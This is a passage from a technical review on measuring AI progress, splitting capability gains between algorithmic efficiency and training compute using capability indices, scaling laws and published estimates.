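In practice, the ECI and the time horizon are also not exact relabellings of each other, because they use different tasks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while the time horizon began rising 40% faster in October. If log time horizon were a linear function of the ECI, the sizes and dates of the two accelerations would match. The two measures also sometimes rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 on the ECI in November 2025,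 level with the 150.0 of GPT-5 from August, but its time horizon was 320 minutes against GPT-5's 214. The gap in time horizons could be noise, since the intervals around them overlap widely.

Noise can also make progress appear to accelerate. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They advise using the method to flag cases for further study, alongside other evidence.

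Relabelling the scores affects the residual less than the index itself, because the formula for A divides index growth by the slope k. If an analyst multiplies every score by ten, k also rises tenfold and A is unchanged. Even a nonlinear relabelling leaves A unchanged if the analyst remeasures the slope at each level. With the baseline slope of 6.5, multiplying training compute by 2.7 raises the index by 6.5 points, which lengthens a 10-minute horizon to 25 minutes and a 4-hour horizon to nearly 10 hours. Measured in minutes, the second gain is 24 times the first, but the slope is also 24 times as steep, so the implied growth of A is the same. Using one slope for the whole range, as the baseline does, introduces an error. Claims about capability itself, such as "progress has nearly doubled in speed", depend entirely on the scale because they involve no division by a slope.

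### Measuring output in compute or in dollars

A model's capability can be measured by its effective compute, which is the training compute that a fixed reference method would need to match it. The slope is then 1 by definition, and the baseline's gain of 15 ECI points a year becomes a tenfold increase a year.

Measuring a model's capability by the compute a reference method would need to match it gives every step on the scale a definite meaning, but it requires knowing how the reference method would perform with far more compute. If the measure grows tenfold a year, matching a model from five years later would take 100,000 times the compute. No lab can run that experiment, so researchers have to extrapolate a line fitted to much smaller runs. The old method might also level off below the newer model's capability, in which case no amount of compute would be enough and the measure would be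 undefined. The result also depends on the size of the runs an analyst compares, because Gundlach and colleagues found that some innovations save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) follow the national accounts in measuring output in dollars at constant quality. They estimate that US spending on AI compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, annual increases of 145% and 142%. They then ask how much more AI output a dollar buys, treating two kinds of output separately.

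For inference, the running of finished models, they sort models into tiers by benchmark performance. Each month they record the lowest price per token in each tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and they chain the monthly price changes into an index. The price falls 97% a year, so a dollar buys about 35 times as many tokens of the same quality as it did a year earlier. But answers have also grown longer, by a factor of about 2.2 a year. Adjusted for length, the price falls 94% a year and a dollar buys about 16 times as much. Spending grew 2.45-fold in 2024, and multiplying that by 16 gives 39-fold growth in inference output.

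For training, Korinek and McKelvey use Anson Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Physical compute also rises threefold, so training output grows almost ninefold. When they combine the two kinds of output, they get growth of 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025.

When growth is this fast, the total depends heavily on how the rates for training and inference are averaged. Korinek and McKelvey assume that compute is split equally between the two, and their total for 2024 is the simple average of 3,798% for inference and 782% for training, which is 2,290%. Averaging the log growth rates with the same weights would give about 1,750%. The two methods would give nearly the same result at the growth rates of an ordinary economy.

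These figures also differ from the ECI in that they measure the total output of an industry, which rises when companies run more chips even if no model improves. The quality adjustment comes from falling prices for existing levels of performance, and a new top tier enters the index only in the month after it appears, so the first arrival of a new capability adds nothing. Korinek and McKelvey stress that benchmark gains may not translate into economic value. Their method also assumes that the profit margins of companies selling inference stayed about the same. If margins fell, the resulting price cuts would look like efficiency gains. A growth account that used their output measure would need total compute as its input, since one model's training compute could not explain the output of every data centre in the country.

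### Which models count

An analyst also has to decide which models to follow. The usual capability series follows the best model available at each date, whatever it costs to run, while the price index follows the cheapest model at each fixed level of capability. The two can differ a lot. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, with an ECI of 150.0, and a cheaper version called GPT-5 mini, which scored 144.2, higher than the 142.3 of o1, the company's leading model eight months earlier. A series of best models includes only GPT-5, so measured output leaves out the gain from research that made o1's level of capability cheaper, while the inputs still include the cost of that research.

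Tracking small models can overstate algorithmic progress, because developers often train them on the outputs of larger models, a technique called distillation. A distilled model's own training compute leaves out much of the compute that produced its abilities, so comparing its score with that compute alone credits algorithms with gains that came from the larger model's compute. *A Rosetta Stone* therefore excludes distilled models from its estimates of algorithmic progress.

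Most published series include only released models. METR publishes a horizon once a model is public, sometimes long after starting the measurement. The delay between finishing a model and releasing it affects measured growth rates only if the delay changes. Suppose a lab's internal models improve by 15 points a year, and over one year the lab shortens its delay from six months to three. Its public models then gain 15 months of progress, or 18.75 points, in 12 months. This apparent acceleration of 25% comes entirely from the release schedule. Internal models are more relevant to the second level of the account regardless of release timing, because a lab can use them for research before it sells them. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic used the company's own internal index.

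### Narrow and broad capability

A single index also hides which abilities improved. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which is useful for finding better algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful across the economy. The feedback from more capable models to better algorithms depends only on narrow capability, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without a matching gain in broad capability and with little change in the economy. They think this could happen if AI improves fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimising code, while progress on other tasks is delayed because labs lack the data.

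Existing indices fall at different points between the two. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The ECI is broader, though its benchmarks are probably weighted towards mathematics and reasoning. Ho and colleagues found signs of specialisation when they compared models' actual scores with those predicted from general ability. Several Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, so a model might have a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155.

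The residual depends on which capability index is used. If a lab moves its best researchers and its data budget from general writing to programming, growth on a programming index will rise and growth on a broad index may fall, even if the lab's research productivity hasn't changed. An economist studying a factory with two products would weight the growth of each by its share of revenue. AI companies sell both kinds of capability in one product, so there are no separate revenues to use as weights, and the choice of index has to depend on the question being studied. The programming index is needed to study whether AI research is speeding itself up, and the broad index to measure AI's contribution to the economy.

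### Capability and efficiency as separate outputs

In Tadepalli's two-part model, capability means the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency means the work done per unit of compute used to run models, whereas A concerns the compute used to train them. Tadepalli also counts improvements in quality at the same cost, such as better code, as efficiency, on the assumption that doing a task very well is worth the same as doing it adequately for less money.

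No one has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the share of work AI can do from time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, then estimates how much of the total work lies in tasks beyond each length. In METR's data, the share left to humans shrinks by about 60% each time the horizon doubles. If AI could do 90% of the work, one doubling would raise that to 96% and a second to 98.4%. With horizons doubling every 131 days, the share left to humans shrinks at a log rate of 2.5 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better algorithms, which gives a rate of 1.2 a year for algorithms alone, compared with 0.92 for efficiency.

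The sharp cut-off is the weakest step in this conversion. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Task length therefore poorly predicts which tasks a model can do, and research may depend heavily on the ones it fails.

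The separation still matters because neither output can substitute for the other. If a model cannot design a certain experiment, a thousand copies of it cannot either, however cheap they are to run. A model that can do nearly everything adds little to research if a lab can afford to run only a few copies. An account that uses the best ECI score as its only output leaves out reductions in running costs, and one based on prices at fixed performance leaves out new abilities.

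### The case for a scale tied to compute

For the first residual, the ECI's practical advantage over the alternatives is that it rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues can therefore define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI, so that a 1% increase in training compute always raises capability by about 6.5%. Ho and colleagues fitted the index without using data on compute or release dates, so the near-linear relationship is an empirical finding. Equal steps in log-odds on tests correspond fairly well to equal multiples of compute over the range of models they studied.

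The size of the unit remains a convention, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that it does not affect their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. If Epoch AI halved every score, the index's response to algorithms would fall from 6.5 to 3.25 points. The rise in research effort needed per point would double, from 15% to 31%, so the product of the two would stay the same.

Economic value need not follow the same scale. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear but warns that other things people care about may not be linear in it. A gain of 10 points could be worth far more to users at 160 than at 120. But a scale tied to compute does give acceleration a precise meaning. If the index starts to rise faster, effective compute has started to grow by a larger factor each year. The remaining task is to divide that factor between A and T.

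## Deriving the effect of compute from scaling laws

Dividing the growth of effective compute between A and T requires the slope k, the index points gained per natural-log unit of training compute. Scaling laws separate the effect of compute from that of the training method, because researchers measure them with the method held fixed, but they predict loss rather than capability. Analysts have therefore mostly estimated k from the scores of released models, whose compute and methods improved together.

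### The exponent in the Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues set out the best-known scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = L₀ + a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L₀ is the floor, the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The fit gave L₀ = 1.69, a = 406.4, b = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (These exponents are unrelated to the α of the benchmark curves and the β of the research equation.)

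A lab with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Since T is about 6 × N × D, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters shrink the second term by α% and the lost tokens raise the third by β%. The best split is the one at which these two changes cancel:

α × a ÷ N^α = β × b ÷ D^β

Substituting D = T ÷ 6N and solving gives

N ∝ T^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ T^(α/(α+β))

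where ∝ means "is proportional to". With this split, N^α and D^β both grow in proportion to T^(αβ/(α+β)). Both loss terms therefore shrink at the same rate, and

L − L₀ ∝ T^(−αβ/(α+β))

The left side is the reducible loss. With the 2022 estimates, the exponent is −0.0952 ÷ 0.62, or about −0.15. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%, and halving the loss takes about 91 times the compute.

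This exponent applies only if the lab increases model size and data together. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a reducible loss of 0.30. Training a model ten times larger on the same amount of text would have cut this loss by only 9%. Compute elasticity falls for the same reason when a lab runs out of new text.

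Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly Gopher's compute budget. The formula gives Chinchilla a reducible loss of 0.25, which is 19% lower than Gopher's. A model already on the optimal line would need 3.8 times the compute to get the same percentage reduction. In a growth account, Chinchilla's gain counts toward A because T did not change.

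*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the exponents by refitting the scaling law to 240 training runs recovered from a chart in the original paper, with each loss read from the colour of its dot. The refit gave α = 0.348, β = 0.366 and a floor of 1.82. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data term by about 13%. With the new exponents, reducible loss falls as T^−0.18, so ten times the compute cuts it by 34%.

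The refit has a larger exponent than the 2022 fit, but extra compute lowers the loss by less because the refit's higher floor leaves less loss to remove. At Chinchilla's budget, the reducible loss is about 0.24 in the 2022 fit and 0.16 in the refit. Ten times the compute would lower the loss by 0.07 and 0.05, respectively.

The exponent also varies with the training text and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found an exponent of 0.093 for small language models, which means that ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by 19%. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the line bends slightly as models grow, so projections from very small models differ from those from larger ones. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that differences in formula, training set-up and curve fitting can change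 a study's conclusions. Even a good fit does not show that a formula is correct, because different formulas can fit the same data almost equally well. On one large set of runs, the Chinchilla formula has an R² of 0.995, and a rival proposed in *Skaling* (2026) has 0.998.

### From loss to benchmark scores

The scaling law gives the effect of compute on loss. To get the effect on a benchmark score, one must multiply by the effect of loss on the score:

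change in score per unit of ln T = (change in score per unit of loss) × (change in loss per unit of ln T)

The first factor depends heavily on where the model starts, because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve that is nearly flat at both ends.

The table shows a hypothetical benchmark on which each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the log-odds of the score. The reducible loss follows the 2022 exponent.

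| Compute | Reducible loss | Benchmark score | Elasticity of reducible loss | Elasticity of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10% | −0.15 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 45% | −0.15 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 86% | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 98% | −0.15 | 0.02 |

The elasticity of the loss is constant, while the elasticity of the score falls by a factor of about 40. The gains are 35, 41 and 12 percentage points, so compute has the largest effect in the middle of the curve. Because no single elasticity describes this benchmark, an account that used raw scores would need a different weight at every level.

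The relationship between loss and scores can also shift over time. Gundlach and colleagues point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes it more useful without making its main phase of training more efficient. Two models with equal loss can therefore have very different scores. Losses are also hard to compare between companies because they depend on the text used to measure them.

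### The slope of the index

The ECI avoids much of this trouble. It converts scores to log-odds, which straightens the S-curve, so the ECI can rise roughly linearly with log compute even though individual benchmark scores do not. Cunningham and colleagues therefore skip the loss and regress the ECI directly on log training compute across models. Their slope of 6.5 means that a model gains about 15 points when compute increases tenfold and 4.5 points when it doubles.

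Those figures assume natural logarithms, but the paper writes "log(compute)" without naming the base. If the base were 10, a tenfold increase in compute would add only 6.5 points and k would be 2.8. In the baseline, A would then grow 45-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold.

The logarithm is almost certainly natural. Cunningham and colleagues use the slope as the elasticity of e^ECI with respect to compute, which is correct only if the log is natural. A similar regression in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses natural logs, gave a slope of 0.22 in the index's original units, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.24. On Epoch AI's published scale, where one original unit equals about 24 points, the slope is about 5.2, much closer to 6.5 than to 2.8.

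The two estimates need not match exactly, because the index changes as results arrive. The slope may soon need to be checked again, because a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* moves the ECI to a Bayesian model. Cunningham and colleagues published their figure two months before that report.

### Compute and calendar time rise together

More seriously, a regression across models that leaves out the date counts some of the algorithmic gains as an effect of compute, because newer models usually have both more training compute and better algorithms.

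Suppose the true slope is 4, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and A triples. The index then rises by 4 × (1.50 + 1.10), or 10.4 points a year. If every model lies exactly on these trends, a regression of the index on log compute finds a slope of 10.4 ÷ 1.50, or 6.9. Using that slope in the formula for the first residual gives

log growth of A = (10.4 ÷ 6.9) − 1.50 = 0

The residual would be zero no matter how fast A actually grew. Real data are less extreme because companies release small models alongside large ones. Comparisons between models of the same age pull the estimate back towards 4, so the result usually falls between the two values.

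The obvious remedy is to add the release date to the regression:

index = constant + k × ln T + c × date

Here c is the yearly gain at constant compute, and c ÷ k is the log growth rate of A. The regression can separate k from c only through differences in compute that the date does not predict. If the correlation between log compute and date is 0.9, the standard error of k is 2.3 times as large as it would be with no correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, it is seven times as large.

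Ho, Denain and colleagues ran this regression by ordinary least squares in an appendix. They found that capability at constant compute rose by 0.37 original units a year (95% interval 0.29 to 0.46) and that A grew about 20-fold a year (interval 7-fold to 40-fold). These figures imply a slope of about 0.12, or 2.9 ECI points. They calculated that A grew only 2.7-fold a year among the most capable models when they used the slope of 0.22 from the regression without a date. They caution that the close link between compute and algorithmic improvements makes it hard to say which contributed more.

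Including the date may not improve the estimate. Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of many models, and random errors in those estimates push the slope on compute towards zero. The regression then attributes part of the effect of compute to the date, which would make A appear to grow faster than it does. Barro described the same problem for badly measured capital.

A cleaner approach is to compare models of different sizes that a developer trained by the same method. *A Rosetta Stone* does this for three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The slopes are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. Their average, 0.168, is about 4.0 ECI points. With that average slope, A in the baseline would grow more than ninefold a year.

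Three model families are a small sample, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why the slope for Llama 3.1 was so low. Slopes within a family may also understate the effect of compute. If a developer trains every size on the same text, the models differ only in their number of parameters, as in the example of a larger Gopher, and the slope misses the gain from also adding data. Still, all three slopes are below the 5.2 and 6.5 from regressions across models, as one would expect if those regressions attribute some algorithmic progress to compute. The baseline's 6.5 is therefore probably too high, which would make its estimate of algorithmic progress too low.

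Comparing models of the same age would still leave some bias, because the size of a training run may depend on how good the developer's methods are. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 note by Parker Whitfill, which argues that correcting for such correlations could reduce one estimate of algorithmic progress by about a factor of ten.

### Gains that depend on scale

The calculation so far assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing two language model designs. The older one, the LSTM, processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, processes many tokens in parallel and underlies nearly all current language models.

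They trained Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 20.5 million, using the same dataset and tokenizer. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, separately for each design. Reducible loss, which is the loss minus a floor of 1.9, fell as T^−0.093 for a modern Transformer and as T^−0.067 for the LSTM. When they reversed four later refinements to the Transformer, its exponent changed only slightly, to −0.089. The refinements therefore mostly shifted the scaling line, whereas the change from LSTM to Transformer made it steeper.

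Because the Transformer's line is steeper, its compute advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. If we set the two reducible losses equal, the ratio of the LSTM's compute C to the compute a Transformer needs to match it is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28. This ratio nearly doubles each time C grows tenfold. In the experiments, it was 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at 2.5.

The split between compute and algorithms therefore depends on the order of the calculation. The table gives reducible losses from the fitted lines at two budgets near the experimental range.

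| Design | 10¹⁶ operations | 10¹⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 2.88 |
| Modern Transformer | 2.80 | 2.26 |

A lab that moves from the top left of this table to the bottom right switches from the LSTM to the Transformer and increases its compute budget. Counting the extra compute first, while the lab still uses the LSTM, attributes 39% of the log improvement to compute and 61% to the Transformer. Counting the Transformer first attributes 54% to compute and 46% to the Transformer. Both calculations use the same four numbers, but they differ in how they assign the part of the gain that requires both the Transformer and the larger budget.

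This shared part becomes much larger at the scale of real models. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations and estimate that the change from LSTM to an early Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. The total reduction reaches 3,360-fold when better balancing of model size and data and various smaller improvements are included, but it may be only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations.

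The estimate extrapolates to a 2023 budget some 65,000 times larger than that of the largest Transformer in the experiments, which used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The exact total is therefore unreliable, although scale-dependent changes account for most of it across the cases that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

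Older evidence suggested that algorithmic progress barely changes the scaling exponents. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated threefold yearly progress and also tested models in which the exponents changed over time. The estimated changes were very small, and a model that allowed only this kind of progress predicted held-out data about as well as models with no algorithmic progress. However, that test relied on published results in which compute and time rose together. Gundlach and colleagues controlled the compute themselves, so their evidence on whether exponents can differ is stronger. Even a small difference can matter, as with the LSTM and the Transformer, whose exponents differ by only 0.026.

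Scale dependence also makes the growth of A depend on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but relative to an ordinary Transformer it stays about twice as high and so doesn't grow. The series introduces no new algorithms, so the growth relative to the LSTM comes only from rising training budgets.

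In the extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals min(A, T) × T, and growth has no unique split between A and compute, T, because the split depends on which rises first. Suppose both rise from 1 to 3, which raises capability from 1 to 9. If T rises first, capability goes to 3, and the later rise in A takes it to 9, so each contributes half of the growth in logs. If A rises first, capability stays at 1 until T rises, so compute accounts for the entire gain.

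Fixed elasticities cannot solve this problem. When A and T are equal, 1% more compute alone adds 1% to capability and 1% better algorithms alone add nothing, but the two together add about 2%. An analyst could average the contribution of algorithms over the two orders in which the improvements can be added, which would credit algorithms with a quarter of the growth. That split would be a convention, much like Abramovitz's choice of base period, and would not help predict what happens when only compute grows or only algorithms improve.

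For forecasts, the important case is when compute stops growing. The more hopeful reading from Cunningham and colleagues is that labs found scale-biased algorithms because their compute was growing. Economists call this directed technical change, where the inputs that firms expect to have shape the technology they look for. Cunningham and colleagues add that a lab short of compute could not have checked whether such algorithms worked, and that academic groups already try to some extent to get more from small runs.

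The modest gains at small scale are some evidence against this reading, since researchers with small budgets have long had reason to look for methods that suit small runs. But the best-funded labs mostly weren't looking for such methods, so we can't tell from past results what a large, deliberate search would find. Gundlach and colleagues also note that an algorithm that helps only in large runs may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small trial. A lab without growing compute could therefore miss some of the best ideas, and could not fully use the ones it found.

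### Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

The Chinchilla formula covers only the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Labs now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Cunningham and colleagues report that scaling laws for this phase are largely unpublished, and labs rarely disclose how much compute it uses. An analyst who adds reinforcement learning operations to T has to assume that they raise the index as much as operations in the main phase do.

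Slightly more is known about test-time compute, which a model uses while answering. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that switching from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although the newer models cost much more to run. With a slope of 6.5, a tenfold increase is a gain of 15 ECI points. But the estimate covers only the switch to reasoning models, not the return to further increases in thinking time.

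Cunningham and colleagues derive a rough estimate of the return to inference compute from a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson on trading training compute for inference compute. It implies that one extra ECI point is equivalent to 16% to 35% more inference compute. Each natural-log unit of inference compute therefore adds 3.3 to 6.7 points, compared with 6.5 for training compute. The estimate is weak because it combines separate studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

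The return also seems to fall as spending rises. In a 2026 METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human researchers diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, but it suggests that an elasticity measured at low spending will overstate the effect of spending much more.

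Even the lower figure of 3.3 points would noticeably change the first residual. Korinek and McKelvey found that answer length has grown about 2.2-fold a year. If test-time compute grew at the same rate for the models in the baseline, it would add 2.6 index points a year, half of the 5.2 points that the baseline attributes to better algorithms. Growth in A would then fall from 2.2-fold to about 1.5-fold a year.

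## What published decompositions have found

Published estimates of the yearly growth of A range from about 1.5-fold to 20-fold, with outliers far above that. Researchers have used different measures of capability and studied different models and parts of training. Three of the best-known estimates share an author, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

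### Language-model pretraining from 2012 to 2023

Computer scientists measured gains from better algorithms before large language models existed, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* reviews several cases. Between about 2001 and 2020, programs for linear programming, a standard kind of optimisation problem, became 9 times faster through better algorithms and 20 times faster through better hardware. In a test on logic problems, programs from 2019 running on 1999 computers did about as well as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers. In image recognition, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained published models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or 1.7-fold a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to image-recognition results in 2022 and found a faster rate, 2.5-fold a year.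 They attributed 25% to 70% of the improvement to algorithms.

Anson Ho and colleagues applied the statistical approach to language models in 2024. They studied pretraining, the main phase of training, and left out everything developers do to a model afterwards. They gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, and 231 of these came with the model size, dataset size and date that the method needs. They then fitted

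loss = a × e^(−pt) ÷ N^α + b × e^(−qt) ÷ D^β

where t is the date in years, and N and D are again parameters and training tokens. This is the Chinchilla formula without its floor, and with both terms shrinking over time. Progress at rate p lowers the loss as much as enlarging the model at a log rate of p ÷ α would, and progress at rate q as much as adding data at a log rate of q ÷ β. Because compute is proportional to N × D,

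log growth of A = p ÷ α + q ÷ β

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, A doubles every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or grows 2.7-fold a year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold), which later work usually rounds to threefold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) uses updated data and gives a wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

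The study splits progress between algorithms and scaling in two ways. The simpler one extrapolates the yearly growth rates from 2014 to 2023, which gives a 22,000-fold gain in A and a millionfold increase in training compute. On a log scale, algorithms account for 42% of the growth in effective compute and larger training runs for 58%. Ho and colleagues warn that no models in their data show a gain of even 10,000-fold.

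The other split uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this method, algorithms account for 41% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, 19% between the same 2012 network and GPT-3, and 7% between an early 2018 Transformer and GPT-3. Across all the pairs they compared, Ho and colleagues attribute 5% to 40% of the gains to algorithms and the rest to scaling.

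The formula limits how much progress can be attributed to the Transformer. In a variant of the model, Ho and colleagues assumed that the Transformer cuts the loss by a constant percentage, and found that it was worth 6.6 times as much compute in a run of 10²² operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* lets the advantage grow with scale and estimates it at 352-fold for a run of about the same size. Yet its estimate of total growth in A from 2012 to 2023 is lower, at 3,360-fold compared with Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold. These totals differ by only about a fifth in logs, so the studies differ much more on which innovations mattered than on how much A grew.

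A 3,360-fold change over 11 years averages 2.1-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues take slightly different figures from the same research, 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs and 1.5-fold for small ones.

Results from a public contest support the low figure for small runs. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors train a language model of fixed size to a set loss as fast as they can, using the same data and hardware. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), combines the contest's records with earlier replications of GPT-2 and finds a gain of about 30-fold from 2019 to 2026, or 1.6-fold a year. Including better data and better use of it would raise the total to roughly 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. The contribution from data is uncertain because OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-2. Some of the winning techniques may also work only at the prescribed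 model size.

### Estimates from capability indices

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces loss with the ability score behind the ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues set k to 0.168, the average slope for Llama models, and subtract k × ln T from each model's ability. They treat the remainder as the quality of the model's algorithms. Among the most capable models at each date, excluding distilled ones, this quality rose by 0.297 units a year on the original ability scale, or about 7 ECI points. Dividing by k gives a log growth rate of 1.77, so A grew about sixfold a year.

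By these figures, algorithms account for about 54% of the rise in the best models' ability, which was 0.55 units a year. The other 0.253 units, divided by the same slope, correspond to compute growth of 4.5-fold a year, which is close to the known growth of training budgets.

The sixfold figure depends heavily on which Llama family is used to estimate the slope. Llama 2 alone gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the confidence intervals range from no growth to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models that got the most capability from their compute instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold. The two groups differ because a developer can build a leading model by spending heavily on an inefficient training run.

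Researchers can also use an index to measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures this at 12 score thresholds, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and models released from 2023 to 2025. For each threshold, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave 57-fold.

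The individual rates ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some lines were based on only two models. One reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result by setting a high starting point. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

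Annualizing gains between models released close together can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that sustaining that pace for a year would mean a 5¹²-fold gain, or about 244 million-fold.

### The whole training process

Since 2024, developers have put much more effort into post-training, which includes instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and any other training after pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that capability gains increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Estimates that cover only pretraining leave out these gains.

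In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the existing estimates for Epoch AI and guessed that A grows about tenfold a year when all training compute is counted, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He based this on judgement rather than a fitted model, and writes that it might change from one day to the next. As a check, he cites a comparison of OpenAI's models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies slower growth of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. On that test, gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3, though it used about as much training compute.

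Ho also doubts that new algorithms alone could produce a tenfold annual gain. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, came out nearly six years after GPT-2, and at tenfold a year A would have grown about a millionfold in that time. The two designs do not look different enough to explain that much growth. He suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and much of the rest from a few older innovations that save more compute in larger runs. The measured gain would be real under either explanation. But if better data is responsible, the residual includes the effect of an input that developers pay for. If scale is responsible, part of the residual would disappear once training runs stopped growing.

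*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also estimates growth of about tenfold a year, but in effective compute rather than in A alone. Its estimate is the product of cheaper hardware (1.5-fold), larger spending on hardware (2.5-fold) and better algorithms (A). The first two multiply to 3.75-fold, which leaves about 2.7-fold for A. In logs, cheaper hardware contributes 18% of the growth, larger spending 40% and algorithms 43%. If A itself grew tenfold and training compute grew 4.5-fold, effective compute would grow 45-fold.

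### The residual in task time

For the consulting-task experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, the economist Ali Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and randomly assigned each of them to work with one of 13 language models or without one. Tasks took 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and analysing the results of a trial. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 if it was good.

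Merali ran one regression of log task time on the model's release date and another on its training compute. Each month of later release cut log time by 0.0069, or 0.083 a year. Each tenfold increase in compute cut it by 0.0608. Compute grew about sixfold a year over the sample, so its yearly contribution was

0.0608 × log₁₀(6.2) = 0.048

which leaves the residual of 0.035.

The abstract attributes 56% of the gain to compute and 44% to algorithms, but dividing these coefficients (0.048 by 0.083) gives 58% for compute and leaves 42% for the residual. Using unrounded figures makes no difference. The paper's closing discussion gives the 58/42 split.

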